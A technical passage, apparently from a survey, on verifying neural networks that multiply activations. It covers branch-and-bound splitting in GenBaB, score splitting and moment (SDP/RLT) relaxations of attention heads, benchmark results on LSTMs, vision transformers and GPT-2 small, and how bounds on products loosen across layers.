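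For piecewise-linear networks, Marabou can also write out its proof for a separate program to check, which addresses numerical errors. Proof output does not yet cover bilinear terms. In principle, covering them would add little information to the proof, because the checker could recompute the McCormick planes from the ranges in each subproblem.

Even tools that only search for counterexamples need to encode attention in a form the solver can process. Concolic testing runs a program on a real input, records the conditions that determined its path, and asks a solver for an input that takes another path. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) notes that the tool PyCT has no such encoding of attention. Several of Marabou's developers have meanwhile worked on better linear bounds for attention. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*,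 by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two families of adjustable linear relaxations for the inner products in attention.

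## How much does splitting the ranges of the factors help?

The verifier α,β-CROWN splits ranges as a global solver does, but it bounds each piece by linear bound propagation, so a GPU can process many pieces in parallel. It could originally split only ReLUs. GenBaB, a branch-and-bound framework by Shi and colleagues, extended splitting to products, divisions and smooth functions.

### How GenBaB chooses a split

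GenBaB can split any neuron that feeds at least one nonlinear operation. In an attention head, a query coordinate feeds one product per key, so splitting it once tightens the bounds on all of these products. An LSTM's cell value feeds two operations, so splitting it tightens the bounds on both.

A ReLU has one sensible place to split, at zero. For other operations, GenBaB uses the point that leaves the least space between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two sides of the cut, added up over all the operations that the neuron feeds. For a bare product, this point is always the midpoint. One pair of planes encloses a volume of (w_x w_y)²/2, so cutting the range of x at a fraction s of its width leaves

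( s² + (1 − s)² ) · (w_x w_y)²/2

which is smallest at s = 1/2, where half of the volume remains. The best point differs from the midpoint when the neuron also feeds a curved function. In an LSTM example that Shi and colleagues draw, the verifier splits a cell value at 0.86.

Searching for the best splitting point during verification would take time, so GenBaB computes a table of points in advance for a grid of ranges within [−5, 5]. During a proof it uses the closest entry, or the midpoint of the range if the table has no valid entry. The table for products takes 800 megabytes because it covers four endpoints with about 100 possible values each, or roughly 100 million combinations. Building the tables took about 12 minutes for an LSTM or a vision transformer, and is needed only once per model.

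GenBaB also has to decide which neuron to split. Computing the true bound after every possible split would take too long, so it computes an estimate. Let u be a candidate neuron. GenBaB updates the relaxations of the operations that u feeds and obtains a bound on the margin of the form

h ≥ a·u + c

During the first verification attempt, the verifier stored linear bounds on u in terms of the network's input. It now replaces u in the term a·u with the stored lower bound if a is positive, or the upper bound if a is negative, and minimises the result over the input box. This skips the layers between u and the input. An older rule for ReLU networks drops the term a·u instead.

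The shortcut makes a large difference in networks with a single kind of activation. On a four-layer network with sine activations, a generalised version of the older rule with splits at the midpoint proved 9 of 100 properties. The new estimate raised this to 56, and the table of split points to 60. On a GELU network of the same size, the three methods proved 64, 74 and 82. Shi and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on networks with products.

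After a split at p, the verifier has to use the fact that u ≤ p in one half. It does this by adding β(u − p) to the margin, with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive in that half, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. The verifier can tune β to maximize the bound.

After a split, GenBaB saves time by leaving the ranges of all other neurons unchanged, which makes splitting the factors of a product less effective. In the gated unit from the solver example, x = 2 + r, y = 2r and the margin is z − y + 0.6, with a true minimum of 0.1. If the verifier splits only the range of x and leaves that of y unchanged, the pieces near the minimum have to be narrower than about 0.13 before the bound becomes positive. If it narrows both ranges with each split, a width of 0.45 is enough. GenBaB can also narrow y, but only through further splits. In a transformer, it also keeps the old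 ranges for the scores that enter the softmax, even after a split has tightened the bounds on the products from which they are computed.

Later versions of α,β-CROWN reduce this problem. They include a procedure called Clip-and-Verify, which tightens the ranges inside the network during splitting, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Its developers report that it can cut the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions. The results below predate Clip-and-Verify.

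### Results on LSTMs, transformers and power grids

Shi and colleagues trained two LSTMs and four vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the models to resist attacks that change each pixel by up to 1/255 and verified them at the same radius. They removed images that plain CROWN could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept at most 100 of the rest per model. They limited each proof to 300 seconds. They also tested an MNIST LSTM from the PROVER experiments at a radius of 0.01, without removing the easy images.

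The last row of the table is a different kind of problem. A network takes the power demands in an electricity grid and outputs a plan for running the power plants, and the verifier has to prove that the plan satisfies physical constraints such as the balance of supply and demand. The constraints themselves contain products, squares and sines.

| Model | Specialised verifier | Tuned bounds, no splitting | With splitting | Not refuted by an attack |
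|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST LSTM, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 LSTM, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 LSTM, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 56 | 69 |
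| Power flow | – | 16 | 22 | 22 |

The specialised verifier is PROVER for the LSTMs and DeepT for the transformers.

On the LSTMs, splitting helped only a little. Tuned bounds without splitting left 191 properties open across the three models, and splitting settled 11 of them, or 6%. On the MNIST model, α,β-CROWN's tuned bounds gave 19 more proofs than PROVER, and splitting added 2. Lin and Hong's splitting of LSTM gates also left most failures unresolved at 7 time steps.

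On the transformers, splitting settled 220 of the 278 open properties, or 79%. The numbers without splitting are very low partly because Shi and colleagues had removed everything that plain CROWN could prove. The percentages are therefore shares of the hard cases, not of all images.

Another test, which kept the easy cases, used 500 MNIST images at a radius of 0.02 and three single-layer self-attention networks of increasing size. Splitting raised the number of properties proved from 444 to 450 on the small network, from 388 to 455 on the medium one and from 176 to 232 on the large one. An attack found no counterexample for 463, 479 and 482 properties respectively, so 250 remained open on the large network even with splitting. An earlier verifier by Wei and colleagues (2023) had proved 206 properties on the large network, more than α,β-CROWN did without splitting.

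### Splitting only the ReLUs

The vision transformers contain ReLUs in their feed-forward layers and products in their attention heads. To see which splits produced the gain, Shi and colleagues repeated the test, splitting only ReLUs.

| Model | No splitting | ReLUs only | All operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 |
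| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Power flow | 16 | 21 | 22 |

Splitting only ReLUs produced 213 of the 220 additional proofs on the transformers. Allowing the verifier to split other operations too added one or two proofs per model. In the power-flow test, the rule for choosing which neuron to split mattered more than which kinds of operation the verifier could split. With an older rule, splitting only ReLUs proved 18 properties instead of 21.

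The width of the ranges may explain this. If a ReLU's input ranges over [−0.05, 0.05], its upper line misses the function by 0.025 at zero, and one split removes this error. A product whose factors both have ranges of width 0.1 has a worst error of 0.0025, and halving one range removes half of that. The ReLU split thus removes 20 times as much error. A query coordinate appears in one product per position, so splitting it tightens all of those products, which makes up some of the difference. For ranges of width 1, the ReLU split would remove only twice as much error as the product split, so splitting products may be more useful at radii larger than 1/255.

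The seven extra proofs on the transformers don't measure what splitting products alone can do, because GenBaB could also split the transformers' exponentials, divisions, squares and square roots. Shi and colleagues did not test splitting only the products, so product splits might also have settled some of the properties that ReLU splits settled. The 58 remaining open properties may be false, need more than 300 seconds, or depend on products whose relaxations are still too loose.

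The result also depends on having ReLUs to split. LSTMs and transformers with SwiGLU layers have none. In those networks, the verifier can split only smooth functions and products, and splitting never makes these exactly linear.

### Splitting attention scores

Ataei splits the range of the attention score instead of the ranges of its factors. The method divides the range of one key's score at the midpoint and bounds the head's output separately for the inputs on each side. Like a global solver, it discards pieces that cannot contain a new worst case. The highest bound among the remaining pieces is an upper bound on the head's output.

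Unlike the results for GenBaB, this method has a theorem that bounds the remaining error. As the score ranges shrink, the error falls to at most η·R. Here R is half the difference between the largest and smallest values that the head can read, measured along the output direction of interest, and η is a bound on the part of the score that contains the query's perturbation times the key's perturbation.

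For example, let the query be 1 + u and the key 1 + v, where u and v each lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. The score is

1 + u + v + uv

and ranges from 0.81 to 1.21. Only the last term multiplies two perturbations, so η = 0.01. With R = 1, repeated splitting of the score brings the error down to at most 0.01. If the query is fixed, then u = 0 and η = 0, so splitting closes the gap entirely.

An error can remain after splitting because the relaxation treats uv as a separate variable. Splitting restricts the relaxed score but does not force this variable to equal u times v. The true score can therefore differ from the relaxed one by up to η, which changes the output by at most Rη after the softmax.

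Removing the remaining error would require splitting the query or the key. Halving the radius of the query's perturbation halves η, but covering a 64-dimensional ball takes at least 2⁶⁴ balls of half its radius. The remaining error matters less at small radii, because η shrinks with the square of the radius.

Ataei tested score splitting on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using one prompt and five keys per head. Each token, including the query's, could move by 1% of its length. Before splitting, the median gap between the upper bound and the best output found by search was 8.7% of the output's range of motion. Splitting with a budget of 24 convex problems per head reduced it to 2.0%. On the 24 hardest heads, with tokens allowed to move by 0.2%, the median gap fell from 3.7% to 0.49%. The best known outputs did not change, so all of the improvement came from tighter upper bounds. Solving one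 convex problem took a median of 22 seconds before splitting, which suggests that the full budget takes about nine minutes per head.

As with GenBaB, the size of the improvement depends on which split is chosen. The runs above split the key with the largest potential error in its softmax weight. This error is often harmless, because extra weight on a key raises the output only if the key's value is above the weighted average. A better rule computes an error bound for both halves of every possible split and picks the key whose worse half has the smallest bound. On 72 heads, this rule reduced the median gap to 1.3%, compared with 2.9% for splitting by softmax weight error.

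### Stress tests and competitions

When a verifier runs out of time, we usually don't know whether the property was true. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* by building networks whose robustness they can prove by hand. Two of their constructions use attention.

The first is ordinary softmax attention. With its weights and inputs, each query's highest-scoring key stays the same throughout the input set, and the output moves too little to change the predicted class. The second is linear attention, which replaces the softmax with products of nonnegative features, divided by their sum. In each row, one key receives so much of the weight that the output stays close to that key's value.

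| Construction | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Linear attention | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | unsupported |
| Polynomial networks | 16 of 22 | 11 of 22 | 0 of 22 |

Two other tools, Marabou and nnenum, could not process any of these networks. The perfect scores show that verifiers can now handle small attention layers, here with at most 32 tokens, but they are weak evidence that splitting products works. The real margins are probably large, because the hand proofs use general limits on how fast attention can change, and these limits overestimate the true change. PyRAT needed only 6 seconds on average for the softmax instances, and Kaulen and colleagues describe it as splitting inputs or ReLUs, not products.

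The polynomial networks are a harder test. They raise each hidden value to a power between 2 and 22, and their input boxes lie very close to the decision boundary. In a separate series of tests, Troxell and colleagues kept the power at 10 and moved the box closer to the boundary. α,β-CROWN proved all five properties at a distance of 0.005, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001. These proofs took 6 to 10 seconds on average out of the 300 allowed, so extra time for splitting rarely helped. However, the labels of these instances are less certain than those of the attention instances, because they are based on a numerical search from 50 starting points that found no crossing of the boundary. Some of the timeouts may therefore be on false properties.

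Competition rankings are weak evidence of how well a tool handles products. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB according to its developers, won in both 2025 and 2026. But the final score adds up results from all benchmarks, many of which contain only ReLU networks. The power-flow benchmark was in the extended track in 2025, which means that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include it in the regular track. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of vision transformers, according to Ladner and colleagues, but one can't tell from a tool's score on such networks whether splitting products contributed to it.

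## What is gained by relaxing all the products of a layer together?

Branch and bound narrows the ranges of the factors, but within each piece the verifier still relaxes every product separately, so it can miss relationships between products. For example, the score ab − ab is zero for every input, yet separate envelopes let it range from −2 to 2. A moment relaxation, also called a Shor relaxation, puts all the products into one matrix so that constraints can link them.

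### One matrix for all products

Collect the variables in a vector x. The matrix xxᵀ has the product xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j, so every quadratic function of x is linear in x and this matrix. The relaxation replaces xxᵀ with a symmetric matrix X of new variables. Requiring X = xxᵀ would be exact but not convex, so the relaxation requires only that the larger matrix

[ 1 xᵀ ]
[ x X ]

is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. Minimising a linear function under this condition is a semidefinite program.

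Requiring X to be positive semidefinite expresses the fact that squares are never negative. If we square any linear function c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, multiply out, and replace each product with the matching entry of X, the result must be at least zero. X is positive semidefinite exactly when this holds for every choice of coefficients. The name "moment" comes from probability, because if x were random, its mean and the averages of its products would fill the matrix.

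For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] and we want a lower bound on (x₁ + x₂)², which the relaxation writes as X₁₁ + 2X₁₂ + X₂₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the McCormick inequalities allow all three entries to be −1, so they give a lower bound of −4. Semidefiniteness raises the bound to 0, the true minimum, because the expression is the square of a linear function. The score ab − ab doesn't need semidefiniteness, because both products use the same entry of X and cancel.

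For a single product with no squared terms, semidefiniteness adds nothing to the McCormick envelope, which is already the convex hull. Semidefiniteness also sets no upper limit on the squares. The semidefinite relaxation can therefore give an infinite bound even when every variable has a finite range, as Anstreicher (2007) points out in *Semidefinite Programming versus the Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*.

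### Multiplying constraints

Multiplying pairs of bounds gives the McCormick inequalities, which supply the missing limits. The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) multiplies any pair of linear constraints, including equations, in the same way.

Take the gated unit with x = 2 + r and y = 2r, whose factors satisfy y = 2x − 4. Multiplying this equation by x gives

z = 2X₁₁ − 4x

where z stands for xy and X₁₁ for x². Semidefiniteness implies (x − 2)² ≥ 0, and therefore X₁₁ ≥ 4x − 4. Combining the two gives z ≥ 4x − 8, which is the constraint z ≥ 2y that the four McCormick inequalities do not imply. The lower bound on z − 2y rises from −2 to 0, the true minimum. Both steps are necessary. With only the multiplied equation or only semidefiniteness added to the McCormick inequalities, the bound stays at −2.

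For two variables in a box, Anstreicher calculates that adding the semidefinite constraint to the McCormick inequalities removes exactly 75% of the volume they allow for the variables and their products. The remaining region is the exact convex hull, as *Computable representations for convex hulls of low-dimensional quadratic forms* (2007) shows. With three or more variables, combining the two is no longer exact in general, according to *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (Qiu and Yıldırım, 2023).

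The earlier function −(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃), with each variable in [−1, 1], illustrates this. Its maximum is 1, but the relaxation allows each product to be −1/2 and gives 1.5. The McCormick inequalities allow this too. Multiplying three constraints at a time closes the gap:

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃) + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) = 2 + 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

The left side is never negative on the box, so the sum of the three products is at least −1. The cubic terms cancel here, but in general they need their own variables, and the relaxation quickly becomes too large. Adding the conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy does not solve this problem, because they leave every finite bound unchanged, as Yıldırım (2025) proves in *Relaxations of KKT Conditions do not Strengthen Finite RLT and SDP-RLT Bounds*.

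Anstreicher compared the relaxations on 15 quadratic problems with 30 variables in [0, 1]. The gap in the table is the distance from the bound to the true optimum, as a percentage of the optimum.

| Constraints on the products | Average gap | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| McCormick | 76.9% | about 1 second |
| Semidefinite, with upper limits on squares | 5.6% | about 1 second |
| Both | 0.4% | over 200 seconds |

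In eight of the problems, the combined bound matched the optimum to two decimals. The same methods did poorly on the problem of placing n points in a unit square as far apart as possible. For every n up to 50, the semidefinite bound on the smallest squared distance was 1 + 1/(n − 1), and adding the McCormick inequalities did not lower it, although the true distance shrinks towards zero as n grows. Anstreicher attributes the poor bounds partly to the problem's symmetry.

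### How far separate envelopes can fall behind

When no variable occurs in more than one product, the separate envelopes add up to the exact convex hull. Boland and colleagues studied sums whose products share variables, comparing the gap between the upper and lower McCormick bounds with the gap for the convex hull over the box [0, 1]ⁿ. McCormick's gap is less than twice as large if all coefficients are positive. If every pair of variables occurs with a random coefficient of 1 or −1 and n is large, McCormick's gap at the centre of the box is almost certainly at least √n/4 times as large. It is never more than 600√n times as large, whatever the coefficients.

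The square root comes from cancellation between positive and negative coefficients. At the centre, each product's envelope allows a range of width 1/2, so the n(n − 1)/2 envelopes together allow a width of n(n − 1)/4. The convex hull's width there is half the difference between the largest and smallest total coefficient of any cut of the graph that connects the variables in each product. With random signs, the coefficients in a cut largely cancel, so this width grows only in proportion to n^1.5. For n = 768, the length of a token vector in the language model GPT-2 small, Boland and colleagues' estimates put the ratio of the two widths above 11. Trained weights are not random signs, so the loss in an attention score may be quite different.

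When two vectors x and y vary in separate boxes centred on zero, the moment relaxation overestimates the largest value of xᵀQy by a factor of at most Grothendieck's constant, whatever their dimensions.

### A moment relaxation of an attention head

Ataei applies this idea to a complete attention head and bounds its output along one chosen direction. The vector of variables contains the perturbation of every token and all the attention weights a₁, …, aₙ. Its moment matrix therefore has entries for the products of query and key perturbations, which determine the scores, and for the products of attention weights and token perturbations, which determine the output. The scores and the output are both linear functions of this matrix.

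The softmax remains. If sⱼ is the score of key j and τ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, then

aⱼ = e^(tⱼ), with tⱼ = sⱼ − τ

The relaxation bounds each weight below by the exponential and above by its secant, the chord over the range of tⱼ. The lower constraint, aⱼ ≥ e^(tⱼ), is convex, and solvers can handle it exactly using the exponential cone, so all the error comes from the secant. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, its logarithm has a range of width 0.41, and the secant exceeds the exponential by at most 0.010. Halving the width reduces this error to about a quarter.

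Adding products of constraints tightens the relaxation further. Attention weights sum to one, so their domain is not a box, and *Convexification of bilinear terms over network polytopes* (2023) notes that McCormick relaxations are often weak on such domains. Ataei multiplies the equation Σⱼaⱼ = 1 by every token perturbation and every weight. Another product, (aⱼ − lower bound)(upper bound − aⱼ) ≥ 0, limits how far the entry for aⱼ² can exceed the square of aⱼ. On synthetic heads, the error shrank with the square of the perturbation radius when the relaxation included this constraint, but only with the radius to a power between 1.1 and 1.35 when it used the weaker constraint aⱼ² ≤ aⱼ.

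Ataei's main theorem bounds the difference between the relaxation's value and the true maximum:

error ≤ K + ηR + ½ Σⱼ wⱼνⱼ

K is the most that the secants' error can add to the output. As in score splitting, η bounds the part of the score that is a product of two perturbations, and R is half the spread of the values. wⱼ is the width of weight j's range, and νⱼ is the most that token j's value can change when the token is perturbed. Halving all perturbations reduces each of the three terms to about a quarter, because the secant error depends on the square of a width, η depends on the product of two radii, and wⱼ and νⱼ are each proportional to the radius.

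The proof starts from any solution of the relaxation and takes the token perturbations from the matrix's first column. These form an allowed input, so the head's true output for them cannot exceed the true maximum. The three terms limit how far the relaxed output can differ from this true output. The constants do not depend explicitly on the context length or the dimension, though both can have an effect through the lengths of the token vectors.

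A better analysis could not replace the squared radius in the error bound with a higher power. Ataei constructs an attention head with two keys, one of which varies in a disc, where the error is at least a positive constant times the squared radius.

### Separating where a head attends from what it reads

A simpler certificate first computes which attention weights the score ranges allow. It then gives every key its highest possible value and sorts the keys to find the allowed weights that maximise the output. Ataei's program took 1.4 seconds for a million keys, but the error is proportional to the radius rather than to its square.

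For example, suppose that a head attends to a fixed key with score 0 and value 0 and to another with score t/2 and value 1 − 2t, for t in [−0.1, 0.1]. A higher score comes with a lower value. The output is largest at t = −0.1, where it equals 0.585. The simpler certificate gives 0.615 because it multiplies the highest value, 1.2, by the highest weight, 0.512, although they require opposite values of t. The error of 0.030 is 17% of the output's range. Halving the radius reduces the error to 0.014 but also halves the output's range, so the error is still 16% of the range. On heads of this form, the moment relaxation returns the true maximum, up to solver precision.

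The same limitation applies to any method that uses only the separate ranges of scores and values, including Rezazadeh and Davoodi's exact softmax bound with each value set to its maximum. The difference matters most when the verifier needs high accuracy. To halve the guaranteed error, it must halve the radius with the simpler certificate, but only divide it by √2 with the moment relaxation.

The simpler certificate is nearly exact when one key always receives almost all the attention. Ataei tested the moment relaxation on 6,480 combinations of head, prompt, position and radius in GPT-2 small, but only two had a key that provably kept the highest score throughout the perturbation set.

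### The cost of relaxing one operation at a time

Similar limits were already known for ReLU networks. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) describes how fast verifiers lose accuracy by relaxing each ReLU as a function of only the weighted sum that enters it. Suppose this sum adds n inputs, each in [−1, 1]. If half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the sum is zero and so is the ReLU. But the sum can range from −n to n, so the line that bounds the ReLU from above has height n/2 at zero. Relaxing the ReLU together with its n inputs gives the correct value, because this input is a corner of the box of possible inputs.

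Ataei proves a related result for curved operations, including products. It concerns the remainder after subtracting a function's linear approximation at the unperturbed input, where both the remainder and its slope are zero. If the remainder curves upward in one operation, a linear upper bound has to lie on or above it at both ends of the operation's range. In the middle of the range, the bound is therefore at least the average of the two end values, even though the remainder is zero there. For a product, the same argument uses two opposite corners of the box instead of the two ends. The unperturbed input is in the middle of every operation's range at once, so these errors add up.

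For example, let d coordinates vary in a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, and bound

δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²

Any one square can reach ρ², so bounding the squares separately gives a bound of dρ² on their sum. The true maximum is ρ², because the squares can sum to at most ρ². The moment relaxation includes this limit as the linear constraint X₁₁ + … + X_dd ≤ ρ², so it gives the exact answer. If the inputs formed a box instead, all the squares could reach their maxima together, and separate bounds would also be exact for this sum.

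For a sum of convex operations of one variable, a matrix Q collects their curvatures. If the curvatures are constant, the true maximum of the sum over the ball of radius ρ is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of Q, whereas bounding the operations separately gives at least ρ²/2 times the sum of all the eigenvalues. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest is called the effective rank, and it is 767 for the variance inside GPT-2 small's layer normalisation. In a single layer, tuning the slopes of linear bound propagation cannot remove this gap, because it exists for every choice of linear upper bounds.

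### Tests on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five ordinary sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token vector that a head reads could move within a Euclidean ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the vector's length. These vectors have already passed through layer normalisation, so the tests leave out the earlier layers and the normalisation itself. The output direction was that of the head's unperturbed output.

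The table gives the median error for heads that attend to five tokens, as a percentage of the range over which the output can move. The error is again measured against the exact worst case when the query is fixed, and against the best result of local search when the query varies. The exact worst case took a median of 0.13 seconds to compute. "Separate" is the simpler certificate that treats weights and values separately.

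| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Separate | Moment relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.4 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 2.2 |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 63.6 | 52.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 1% | 217 | 172 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

The moment relaxation was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN (CROWN with tuned slopes) in all 5,760 comparisons. With a fixed query, its error was typically about a quarter of theirs. With a varying query and a radius of 1%, CROWN's error reached 22 times that of the moment relaxation, and α-CROWN's reached 17.5 times. Interval bound propagation had median errors of at least 570% of the output's range.

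The moment relaxation's error, measured against the exact worst cases, grew as the radius to the power 2.04, close to the theorem's prediction of 2. The errors of CROWN and α-CROWN grew at a similar rate (power 2.11), although no theorem guarantees this. So in these tests, the moment relaxation's advantage over bound propagation with a fixed query is a constant factor rather than a better rate.

The moment relaxation is also much slower. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7, while the moment relaxation took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 iterations barely changed its bounds. Ataei did not test bound propagation with splitting, which could use the extra time to process many subproblems on a GPU, so the results show that the joint relaxation is tighter, but not that it is the best use of a given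 amount of computation.

Accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. At 0.1%, the error was within 10% of the output's range in every case, and within 1% in just over half. At 1%, in tests with contexts of up to 13 tokens, only 37% of cases were within 10%. Attention in GPT-2 is very sensitive to its inputs. At the 1% radius, the computed range for a typical head's most uncertain weight spans a factor of about 14. The secant is far above the exponential at this radius, and the theorem's quadratic rate is no longer very informative. The NP-hardness results for boxes also rule out an efficient method that stays accurate on every head when scores can vary this much.

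To test the result on separate operations further, Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a transformer block, subtracted the block's linear approximation, and measured how strongly the remainder could affect a head in the next block. The theory predicted from the second derivatives that separate bounds would exceed the true maximum by a median factor of 140. An effective rank of about 11 accounts for part of this factor. The rest arises because separate bounds can't cancel terms of opposite sign and because the two variables in a product rarely peak together. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were looser than predicted by a factor of 1.26 to 2.34. The loosest bounds were mainly those on the activation functions and the products of attention weights and values. Ataei did not apply the moment relaxation to whole blocks, so nobody has yet shown how much of the looseness it would remove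 in practice.

The size of the matrix is the main obstacle. A head's output depends on each token only through a query, a key and a value of length 64 each, so 192 coordinates per token can replace 768 with no loss of accuracy. Five tokens still require a matrix with 966 rows, and thirteen require 2,510. The median solving time with a varying query rose from 22 seconds for five tokens to 115 for nine and 382 for thirteen. At that rate, bounding each of the 144 heads along one output direction, at one position of a 13-token context, would take about 15 hours when solving them one after another.

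Ataei's proof uses only small parts of the matrix, each containing the query, one key and that key's weight. A verifier could therefore replace the large matrix with one small matrix per key, each with at most 386 rows, and the error theorem would still hold. The problem size would then grow linearly with context length, but Ataei has not measured how much accuracy this version loses.

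## How do loose bounds on products build up across layers and time steps?

A verifier computes each layer's ranges from those of the previous layer. An enclosure that is too wide therefore adds its own error and also widens the boxes on which the verifier builds the next layer's McCormick envelopes.

### How one product passes on errors

Describe each range by its centre and half-width, so that x = x_c + a with |a| ≤ r_x, and y = y_c + b with |b| ≤ r_y. Multiplying out gives

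xy = x_c y_c + x_c b + y_c a + ab

so the product differs from x_c y_c by at most

|x_c| r_y + |y_c| r_x + r_x r_y

This is the half-width of the smallest interval centred on x_c y_c that contains every product. Interval arithmetic, which multiplies the endpoints, gives either the same interval or one that is shorter on one side.

A linear layer follows a simpler rule. If its weight matrix is W, the output's half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) writes it for interval bound propagation. These factors stay the same however wide the input is. A product has no fixed factor. If both inputs have centre c and half-width r, the output's half-width is

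(2|c| + r) · r

For c = 1, a half-width of 0.01 roughly doubles, a half-width of 1 triples, and a half-width of 10 grows twelvefold. Wide inputs therefore grow by a larger factor than narrow ones, and they make the next layer's inputs wider still.

The last term of the rule, r_x r_y, equals w_x w_y/4, the largest error of the McCormick envelope. The other two terms are linear in a and b, so linear bounds can carry them with their signs to the next layer, where they may cancel. Interval arithmetic keeps only the magnitudes, so all three terms accumulate.

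### One product, repeated

Suppose that every layer of a network computes

x → 2x(1 − x)

and that the input lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Both factors depend on the same x, as in a GLU layer. If x differs from 1/2 by d, the output is 1/2 − 2d². The true range therefore shrinks to [0.48, 0.50] after one layer and to [0.4992, 0.50] after two.

The verifier's bounds after the first layer depend on how it encloses the product:

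| Enclosure | Range after one layer |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| One fixed plane on each side | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| Both planes, or an equal mixture | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| True range | 0.48 to 0.50 |

Interval arithmetic allows x and 1 − x to both be 0.6, although they always add up to 1. The linear bounds preserve this relationship when y is replaced by 1 − x. The fixed upper plane then becomes 0.4x + 0.32, which reaches 0.56 at x = 0.6, and the other upper plane becomes 0.72 − 0.4x. Averaging the two planes cancels x and gives an upper bound of 0.52.

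Over several layers, the widths of the ranges develop as follows:

| Layers | True range | Equal mixture | One fixed plane | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0128 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000026 | 0.00037 | 1.6 |

The interval width exactly doubles at each layer while [l, u] stays between 0 and 1, because the new endpoints are 2l(1 − u) and 2u(1 − l), which are 2(u − l) apart. After the third layer, the interval extends beyond 1 and the quadratic term dominates. The next three widths are about 5.1, 33 and 1,200.

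The method causes all of this growth, since the true range is shrinking. Even the fixed planes reverse it. The equal mixture turns a half-width of r into 2r², so its bounds stay only twice as wide as the true range.

### Growth that no verifier can remove

With a wider input range, the same network's outputs actually spread out. From x = −0.1, successive layers produce −0.22, −0.54 and −1.65, and the values keep falling faster, so a sound verifier's bounds must include them.

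Suppose each layer computes x → x², starting from the input interval [0.9, 1.1]. Interval arithmetic is exact here because squaring is increasing on positive numbers. Yet the widths, starting with the input, are 0.2, 0.40, 0.81 and 1.71, almost the same as the interval widths in the previous example. We therefore can't tell from a wide output range alone whether the network or the verifier is responsible.

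If each layer squares its input, the degree of the polynomial doubles at every layer, so three layers compute x⁸ and ten compute x¹⁰²⁴, which is about 10⁴² at x = 1.1. Stacked bilinear GLU layers also double the degree at each layer. In transformers, normalisation and softmax keep the values from growing this way, but this helps a verifier only if its bounds reflect those limits.

### Transformers, layer by layer

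One way to separate the two kinds of growth in a trained network is to compare the certified radius with the size of a change that alters the answer. Shi and colleagues did this in their 2020 tests of transformers with one, two and three layers. They found the nearest word that changes the answer by trying every word in the vocabulary. The table gives average Euclidean distances over ten sentences. These models again omit the division in layer normalisation.

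| Dataset | Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with planes | Nearest word that changes the answer | Planes, share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
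| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

Each added layer divides the radius from intervals by 310 to 1,400, but the radius from planes by only 1.4 to 3.2. With two perturbed words, the radius from planes falls at a similar rate on Yelp, from 0.290 to 0.078 and then to 0.035.

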